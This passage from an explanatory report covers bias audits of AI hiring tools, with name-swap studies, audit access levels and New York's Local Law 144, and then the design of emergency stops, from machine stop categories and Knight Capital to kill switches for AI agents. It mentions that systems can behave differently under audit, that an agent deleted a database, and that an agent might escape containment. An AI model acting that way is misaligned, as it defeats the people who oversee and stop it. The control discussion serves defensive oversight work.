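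The researchers also produced each summary twice with the same name, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the software's random choices. Of the cases in which a new name changed the assessment's tone unusually strongly, 72 to 88 percent also changed that strongly with a new seed. Most of these assessments were therefore unstable whatever the candidate's name. Without knowing anyone's race, an employer could find many of them by running each application twice with different seeds and sending those with very different results to a human reviewer.

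### What a changed name leaves out

A first name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as race, so a gap in scores between two lists of names may not be due to race alone. Using many names per group helps, but not if the lists differ systematically in age or class. Comparing two named groups also can't show whether a model penalizes both, so the auditor needs a copy of the résumé without a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 audit that included such copies, reports that some models scored named résumés lower than nameless ones, while others scored them higher.

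The invented applicants may also differ from real ones. The models in Gao and colleagues' racial comparison accepted between 13 and 91 percent of candidates, while the employers in the 2004 experiment called back only about 8 percent. Results for a lenient screener may not carry over to a selective one, as the effect of Karvonen and Marks's "top 10 percent" instruction shows.

A tool that never receives names has a gap of zero in a name test, but it can still put one group at a disadvantage. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that adverse impact can arise even when developers exclude protected attributes from a model's inputs. The rest of a résumé contains many clues to a candidate's group. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college such as Howard or a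 mostly white university such as Georgetown. The models they tested favored candidates from the Black colleges. A selection-rate audit complements tests with altered inputs because it can pick up the combined effect of all such clues on real applicants, though it can't separate that effect from the effect of differences in qualifications.

### Auditing one decision at a time

The studies above report averages over thousands of pairs, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes rerunning each real application with its protected attributes, and features closely tied to them, set to the values of the advantaged group. The shift is the difference between the original and altered scores. If the altered application falls on the other side of the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision for a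 person to review.

Barach tested this on simple models he had trained himself, one on US census records and one on the COMPAS data. In the census test, a high income stood in for advancing to the next stage. The method flagged 8.0 percent of 14,653 decisions. In 0.9 percent, the person had been rejected but would have passed with the altered attributes. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts found 55 percent of these people, compared with 6 percent when reviewers picked cases by group membership.

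This comparison makes the method look more impressive than it is. Barach defines a harmed applicant as someone whose rejection changes when the attributes change, and the auditor has already calculated both scores. The auditor would find every harmed applicant by selecting the rejected people whose second score passes, which means reviewing just 0.9 percent of decisions. The test therefore shows that the calculation takes only two queries per person, but not that it identifies discrimination by some independent standard. The explanations also need careful reading, because in Barach's worked example the score fell by 38.1 points, but the three factors listed as responsible add up to only 21.5.

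Reversing every flagged decision in the census test raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Features that Barach treated as merit, such as education and weekly hours, were related to sex and race. Someone has to decide before the audit starts which features count as merit, and the method offers no way to check that decision.

### Levels of access

To use Barach's method, an auditor needs only to submit inputs and see the scores. Other claims require more access, and the table lists which claims an auditor can support with each kind.

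| What the auditor can see | Claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A published summary | The reported figures are consistent with one another | Whether the data behind them are correct and complete |
| Responses to the auditor's own queries | This version treats these altered inputs differently, by this much | How it treats untested kinds of input, and what happened to real applicants |
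| Logs and outcomes | Groups of real applicants had these selection rates and, if the outcomes are reliable, these error rates | Why the rates differ |
| Model internals | The model represents race or sex internally, and changing that representation changes its decisions | Whether recruiters follow the model |
| The surrounding decision process | Who set the cut-off, and how recruiters use the score | How the model itself behaves |

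In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Training data or design documents can reveal problems, but the same data and design can produce models that behave quite differently. Queries produce evidence about the finished system. They are also inexpensive and don't require the company to hand over its trade secrets. However, a system can behave differently under audit than in use, so Cen and Alur's claim that the results are guaranteed to match its behavior in practice is too strong.

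Queries also can't rule out failures that nobody has triggered. If an auditor draws 3,000 inputs at random from a tool's normal use and finds no failure, the failure rate in normal use is probably below 0.1 percent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of input. For this reason, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) want auditors to examine the model's internals and development records when the stakes call for more scrutiny.

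Karvonen and Marks's work illustrates what access to a model's internals can add. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between inputs signaling different races, and did the same for gender. For every application, they moved the activity to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percent in every setting they tried. The adjustment also worked when a college was the only clue to race, which suggests that the models had inferred race from it. However, the adjustment lowered one model's score on a test of general knowledge by 3.7 percentage points. It also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets in training, so the researchers could apply it only to models that anyone can download.

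Companies worry that such access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues point to on-site inspections in the nuclear industry, and to software interfaces that would let auditors run analyses without copying the weights. They concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn a developer's intentions from queries, but think they often don't need access to the whole development process. For an ordinary hiring tool, queries combined with logs would probably answer most of the questions in a bias audit. To check a claim that the model never uses race, auditors would need evidence from inside the model, and even that might not be enough.

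### When a result expires

An audit result describes one version of a system in one setting. The gap in favor of white names was 2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o-mini, released about a year later, had a gap of 0.61 points in favor of Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap. An employer that kept its prompt and switched models would have needed a new audit each time. Karvonen and Marks's results show that an employer also needs a new audit if it keeps the model and rewrites the prompt.

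A new cut-off or a different pool of applicants can change the result even if the software stays the same. Suppose a tool takes 3 points off every application with a woman's name, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Only women who would otherwise have scored from 60 to just under 63 lose an interview. The penalty lowers women's selection rate by 2 percentage points if 2 percent of female applicants are in that range, and by 15 points if the next vacancy attracts a pool with 15 percent in that range.

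New York City requires audits yearly, so a tool could change the week after its audit and remain in use for months before the next one. According to Cen and Alur, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to repeat their assessment after a substantial modification and to keep monitoring systems on the market.

Continuous monitoring shortens the time between a change and its discovery. The employer can submit the same set of paired applications every week, and a sudden shift in the answers suggests that the system has changed, even if the provider hasn't announced an update. Fresh pairs and current selection rates can reveal problems that the fixed set misses. But small weekly tests are imprecise. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportion of discordant pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo had, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. An employer that runs 52 independent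 tests a year at the usual 5 percent threshold also has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold or a second test before acting. Monitoring selection rates also detects harm only after people have been rejected.

### Who pays, and what counts as a pass

Cen and Alur distinguish auditors by their relationship to the company. Internal auditors work for it, external auditors are independent but hired by it, and third parties such as regulators and journalists have no contract with it. An external auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Journalists don't have that incentive, but they often have to work without the company's cooperation and so see much less.

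Financial auditing has rules for this conflict of interest. US law restricts auditors' ties to their clients, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act bars the largest online platforms from using the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years. The client still pays the auditor, but these rules limit what the auditor can do to please the client.

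A company may be able to influence an audit through the choice of data, even if the auditor is honest. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules let a company leave certain periods out of the historical data as long as it discloses this. The rules also don't specify how to create test data, and different choices could produce very different results. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a company could also have only the factual sentences of its summaries audited, where names made little difference, and leave out the assessments.

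The parties also have to agree on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. In the earlier example of 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the interval for the impact ratio ran from 0.59 to 1.09. If the auditor presumes that the tool treats both groups equally, the tool passes, because the interval includes a ratio of 1. If the provider has to demonstrate a ratio above 0.8, the tool fails, because the interval extends well below 0.8. A provider that benefits from the first presumption also has little reason to collect more data.

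## What legally required bias audits have shown

Most of the evidence on legally required bias audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, before any other jurisdiction required such audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers have since searched for the published audits and analysed their contents, and the New York State Comptroller has audited the city agency that enforces the law.

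### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the auditor can't have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Candidates can ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

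A tool is covered if it produces a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), under the city's rules this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

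Suppose an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40 percent, and work experience and a writing test 30 percent each. The employer needs an audit. If it swaps the weights of the score and work experience, it no longer needs one, although the software is the same and the score still counts for 30 percent. The employer itself determines whether the law requires an audit.

The penalties are modest for a large company. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, each violation after the first costs $500 to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. At the maximum rate, a year of use without an audit would cost about $547,500. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 2,000 people could owe about $1 million more.

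Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so the published figure might help someone sue the employer.

### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

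The researchers argue that nobody can conclude from these figures that employers are disobeying the law en masse. An employer for which the students found no audit may not use such tools, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report on a page the students missed. Some employers may have paid for an audit and not published it. An outsider can't distinguish the lawful cases from the unlawful ones, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

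The compliance rate is unknown because it depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 published audits would represent 90 percent compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9 percent if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which may be true but was also the most convenient answer for them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs, for example.

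The published results were also suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed people who work in the auditing industry, some of whom believed that many, if not most, tools on the market violate that rule. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These are recollections rather than counts, but employers have a motive to withhold poor results, because a fine for not publishing could easily cost less than a discrimination lawsuit that relies on the published ratios.

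The interviews also showed that auditors often struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's vague terms would let companies pick favorable data. Even an honest employer may have trouble supplying the data, because it typically leases the tool from a vendor that holds much of the information, and the law imposes no duties on the vendor.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no central register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports cover about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

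In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is much higher than the share of individual ratios below 0.8, which was nine out of 386, or 2.3 percent, largely because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, 42 percent of audits would contain at least one. The later collection is also larger. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women overall, and many probably concern small groups, where one or two people can determine the result.

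About 75 percent of the reports used records of real applicants and 16 percent used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which the remaining 9 percent used. Some of the test data had no apparent connection to how the tool behaves. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores average about the same for every group, however biased the real tool is, so such an audit can't detect bias. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

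When auditors pooled real applicants' records from several employers, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some underlying results.

The researchers also couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool in 86 percent of the audits, although the law requires it. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the law specifies. Most of those came from one auditing firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to divide by another group's rate.

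Some auditors and vendors drew sweeping conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Another auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

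### How missing data can reverse a result

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, so the ratios excluded them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including these applicants could change the ratios. For each group, they assumed that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them.

In an invented example, a tool selects 400 of 800 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants. Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. The published ratio for Black applicants is 45 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.90, which is above four-fifths.

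| Assumption about the 100 | Black selection rate | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| All Black, none selected | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.60 |
| All Black, all selected | 190 of 300 (63%) | 1.27 |
| 20 are Black, none of them selected | 90 of 220 (41%) | 0.82 |

Only one applicant in eleven is missing, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.60. In the third row, white applicants are the group below four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.79. The tool still passes under the milder assumption in the last row, that the 100 missing applicants have the same racial mix as everyone else and the white rate stays at 50 percent.

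Across the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, which the researchers concede is unlikely to hold in practice. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others demographically. The 70 percent is therefore the share of results that the missing data could overturn, not an estimate of how many tools are biased.

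The range narrows if the auditor also reports how many of the applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which the records should show. Suppose it selected 45 of the 100. In the worst case, all 55 rejected applicants were Black and all 45 selected applicants were white, which gives a ratio of 0.67. That would still be a failing result, but Gerchick and colleagues are right to recommend the extra figure, since it takes almost no work to calculate.

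### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. They also called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator on one of those calls told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

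The 17 cases are potential violations, and the department didn't commit to investigating all of them. The sample was also unusually favorable, because the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had already published audits. The comparison shows that the department missed problems in the documents it read, but it doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

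The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department received few complaints, through a hotline that misdirected most of the test calls. Applicants would also seldom know they had grounds to complain, since the violation may be the failure to tell them about the tool.

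Timko and Schmidt write that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask the city's technology office for help. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's.

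The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of about 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that three city agencies also issued a policy statement on AI enforcement. The large cases WilmerHale describes concern other laws, such as a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. The extra staff could let the department check hiring tools without waiting for complaints, but that depends on Levine's priorities.

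### How other laws use bias testing

Several states hold employers responsible for discriminatory results without requiring them to commission an audit. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to notify employees that they use AI for such decisions. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Illinois also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The state drafted detailed rules for the notices but postponed the hearing on them in June.

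California's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in discrimination claims. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that also allows evidence of testing, but under it, using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. The law requires notices but no audits. National Law Review gives October 1, 2027 as the start date for the law's framework on hiring tools, but the same outlet's later *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* lists the act as in force from October 1, 2026, possibly because different parts start at different times.

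Colorado enacted a law on automated decisions in May 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general has issued draft rules to implement it.

The approach in California and Connecticut gives employers a reason to care about the quality of a test, because a random-number audit would look bad in court. But the test may stay private until someone sues, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know how the tool treated other people has little basis for a lawsuit. New York's Local Law 144 makes at least some figures public but doesn't require the employer to act on them. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring publication and making the employer explain or correct a low ratio.

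The EU AI Act requires checks at an earlier stage and makes the provider responsible for them. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties don't apply yet. To address the problem of missing demographic data, the article as adopted in 2024 allows providers to process sensitive information such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Checking the data doesn't replace measuring outcomes, because an employer's choice of cut-off can produce a disparity even if the provider's data has no flaws.

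### The federal retreat and *Mobley v. Workday*

Local Law 144 relied partly on federal law to give its published ratios some force, because an employer that disclosed a low ratio had to worry about an EEOC investigation. That worry has faded since the EEOC stopped pursuing complaints based only on disparate impact. The agency also removed its guidance on AI in 2025, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), although federal discrimination law still applies to automated decisions.

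The retreat follows an executive order that President Trump signed in April 2025. According to the order, disparate-impact liability creates a near-automatic presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, so employers have to consider race and balance their workforce to avoid lawsuits. The order treats this as incompatible with treating people as individuals. This argument fits the administration's wider campaign, which includes a January 2025 order declaring that race- and sex-based preferences in diversity programmes violate Title VII (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New York's Employers Are Caught In The Middle*, 2026).

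The concern about incentives is reasonable. An employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by using a lower cut-off for one group, which Title VII forbids. But the presumption is not as automatic as the order suggests, because an employer can defend a tool by showing that it is job-related. Dropping disparate impact would also leave a gap that is especially large for software. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that an employer intended to discriminate, and an employer may not know that the tool it leases disadvantages a group.

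Private lawsuits can still fill some of that gap. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company rather than the employers, claiming that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

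The case against Workday raises two issues that New York's Local Law 144 does not address, because the law places no duties on vendors and its audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. Even if all of Workday's customers had published audits that found no bias, those audits would have provided no evidence about the age claim.

### Whether the audits have reduced discrimination

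No published study appears to show that mandatory bias audits have reduced discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues argue that Local Law 144 makes it impossible for researchers to tell whether discrimination has gone down or up. The published audits aren't enough to measure the change, because employers with bad results may be missing from them. Comparing audits of the same tool over time doesn't help much either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 had a counterpart from 2024, and without version numbers the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed.

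A convincing study would compare how often employers in New York and in similar cities selected applicants from each group before and after July 2023, and it would need to include employers that published nothing. Researchers can no longer test how employers hired in 2022 by sending them applications, but many employers and vendors should still have records from that time, and a regulator could try to obtain them.

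The law may also have discouraged employers from using the tools at all. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided them even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Whether applicants there are better off depends on how fairly the company's recruiters choose without the software, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit those choices.

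## How an emergency stop is built

A bias audit reviews decisions a tool has already made, often over a whole year, while an emergency stop has to end ongoing harm and is only useful if it works fast enough. Engineers have put emergency stops on factory machines for decades, and their standards describe what should happen after someone presses the button. Many of the same design choices come up with AI systems.

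### How machines stop

IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016), an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's own robots. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

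Cutting the power immediately may not be the fastest way to stop a machine. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, after a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, a motor coasts to a standstill unless an outside force keeps it moving. A heavy flywheel can keep turning for minutes, whereas in a category 1 stop the motor can brake it.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but category 2 only to change the operating mode. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine could start moving again. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a use of category 2 that deals with this risk. Some robots that share a space with workers halt with the power on when somebody walks in, while sensors keep monitoring the space. Any movement then triggers an immediate stop.

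The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop be available at all times. The stop must override all other functions without interfering with protective ones, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not start it again. Manufacturers can't use an emergency stop in place of guards and other safety measures.

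The most demanding rule is that the person at the button must not have to consider the consequences before pressing it. The engineers must therefore consider them beforehand. For example, a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it, may have to stay on during the stop because the metal could otherwise come loose.

An engineer can stop an AI agent in similar ways. Suppose an agent is updating customer records. Immediately killing its process resembles a category 0 stop. Letting it finish the current record and then revoking its account resembles category 1. Pausing it with its account still active resembles category 2. The work is then easy to resume, but the agent can still act if the pause fails.

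### The safe state

A safe state is the condition in which a stopped system, and whatever depends on it, causes no further harm. This is simple for a saw, because the danger comes from the moving blade. Once the blade stops, the saw can stay off for a month without hurting anyone.

An aircraft in flight cannot reach such a state immediately. If someone cuts all its power, it still has height and speed, but the crew loses thrust and possibly the means to steer. Its safe state is standing on the ground with the engines off, and getting there may take an hour of controlled flight, during which the important systems have to keep working. The pilots can still switch off a faulty part such as the autopilot, because they can take over its work. ISO makes an exception for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

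Many AI systems are more like the saw. If an employer switches off a tool that ranks job applicants, the applications wait until someone reads them. A system that assigns ambulances to emergency calls is closer to the aircraft, because calls keep coming and a dispatcher has to be ready to take over.

Software can also stop partway through a change. An agent moving 10,000 customer records between two databases might have copied 6,000 and deleted 4,000 of the originals when somebody kills it. Database engineers guard against this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent moves each record in its own transaction, an immediate stop leaves every record in exactly one place.

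### Detect, decide, act, verify

Stopping an AI system takes four steps. First, a person or program has to detect that something is wrong. Somebody then has to decide to stop the system, or have decided in advance what will trigger a stop. The third step is to carry out the stop, for instance by revoking an account or cutting off a server. Finally, somebody has to verify that the harmful activity has ended.

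The stop comes in time only if

detection + decision + action + verification < time to unacceptable harm

where each term on the left is a delay, and the clock starts when the system begins to go wrong. A company has to say beforehand how much harm is unacceptable, or the right-hand side has no value.

The harm ends when the action takes effect, whether or not anyone has checked. The sum should still include time for verification because the first attempt may fail, and the operators need to find out while a second attempt can still help. A cautious plan would therefore leave time for two rounds of action and verification.

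The sum also shows where extra speed is worthwhile. If customers' complaints are the only means of detection and take 30 minutes to arrive, shortening the action from one minute to one second barely reduces the total.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

All four steps went badly at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, on August 1, 2012. The firm's staff couldn't bring a fast automated system under control, although the system didn't use AI. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

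Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While that code was in use, a counting function stopped it from sending more small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

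In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began sending out small orders without detecting that the customers' orders had already been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

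Knight had a chance to detect the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. But the monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit and lagged behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them and didn't know which system to stop.

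Knight had no procedures to guide its staff's decisions in a serious incident. The SEC wrote that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading.

When Knight's staff acted, they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

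Knight also had few ways to tell whether an attempted fix had worked. It had no adequate check on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. Such a check would have shown the problem within seconds of the market opening, and just as quickly shown that removing the new code had increased the flow of orders.

If Knight's loss had grown evenly, it would have grown by about $10 million a minute, so a limit of $100 million would have given the firm about ten minutes to stop the faulty trading. A prepared human team could have met that limit. If it had received an alert after one minute, then taken three minutes to decide, one to disconnect the router and one to check that this had worked, it would have finished in six minutes. The trading would have ended after five, when the router was disconnected, with a loss of about $50 million.

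The result is different with the limit Knight had set for the account in which the trades piled up, a total position of $2 million. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At an even pace, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Only an automatic control could have enforced that limit, but Knight had not connected it to one. Knight did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for certain strategies of one trading group.

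The year before, Knight had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. After an error with test data cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, it mostly made changes to prevent that error from recurring. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case, the first brought under the agency's market access rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was far larger and gave brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

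### Stops that trigger automatically

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices pass a preset limit. In the United States, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The exchanges and their regulator set these limits in advance, so there is almost no delay while someone decides whether a crash is bad enough to stop trading. The 15-minute pause gives people time to find out what is happening.

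A circuit breaker responds only to the quantity it measures. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales were similar in size, about $3.5 billion and $3.15 billion, so they would have had little effect on an index of the whole market. But 37 individual stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. A limit on each stock's price would have been more useful than a limit on the index, and a limit on Knight's own orders would have been more useful still, because it could have stopped the faulty router without stopping anyone else.

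For AI agents, the equivalent is a limit on what an agent does. A company can route its agents' actions through a gateway, a program that inspects each request before passing it on. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular suggests monitoring the gateway for spikes in the number of requests, unusually large transfers of data and repeated refusals of permission. The gateway could, for example, suspend any agent that tries to delete more than 20 records in a minute. But an agent can delete an entire database with a single request, as happened at PocketOS, so the company would have to block such requests or require approval for them.

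Automatic triggers also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose the gateway checks an agent once a minute, and a harmless burst of activity exceeds the limit in one check out of 10,000. A week has 10,080 minutes, so an agent running around the clock would have about one false stop a week, and a company with 100 such agents would have about 14 a day. Its engineers would probably raise the limit, which would also let more real faults through.

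### Where an AI system can be stopped

A factory machine has a stop button within reach, but an AI system runs on equipment and software that may belong to several companies. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for the research centre CSET, describes possible stops at many levels, from the hardware to the software through which a system acts. At each level, whoever has technical control of the stop may not be the system's developer. The table applies this approach to six levels and lists typical owners.

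| Level | Who usually controls it | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data-centre operator | The work on that chip, which other chips may take over | Disconnect a chip running a suspicious job |
| Data centre | Data-centre operator or cloud company | Everything in the building, including other customers' work | Cut the power to the servers |
| Network | Internet provider, cloud company or the user's IT department | Traffic to one address or to many | Block the address from which an attack comes |
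| Model service | The model's provider | The model for all customers | Take one version of a model offline |
| Account | Provider, or the deployer's administrator | One customer or one agent | Revoke an agent's login |
| Tool permission | Deployer, or the company that runs the tool | One kind of action | Let an agent read files but not delete them |

Feldgoise and colleagues stress that stops at the same level can be narrow or broad. At the network level, for instance, an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many. Broader stops are likely to disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident.

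The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the provider can close the account or block the criminal's address. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader stops at once and more coordination between the people who control them. A narrow stop requires precise knowledge. For example, operators can revoke an agent's login only if they know which login it is using. The less they know, the more they have to shut down to be reasonably sure of stopping the agent.

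Companies can prepare in advance to make it easier to stop one agent without stopping others. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises them to inventory their agents and give each agent's workload its own identity, so that an administrator can revoke its access separately. If ten agents share an employee's login, revoking that login stops all ten and locks out the employee.

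According to Feldgoise and colleagues, anyone who orders a shutdown may have to establish where the incident comes from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Finding the answers takes time and may involve several companies. A deployer might notice the problem, the model's provider might have to confirm the cause, and a cloud company might control the servers. If each takes 20 minutes to reach the next, the shutdown starts at least 40 minutes late, however fast the switch is.

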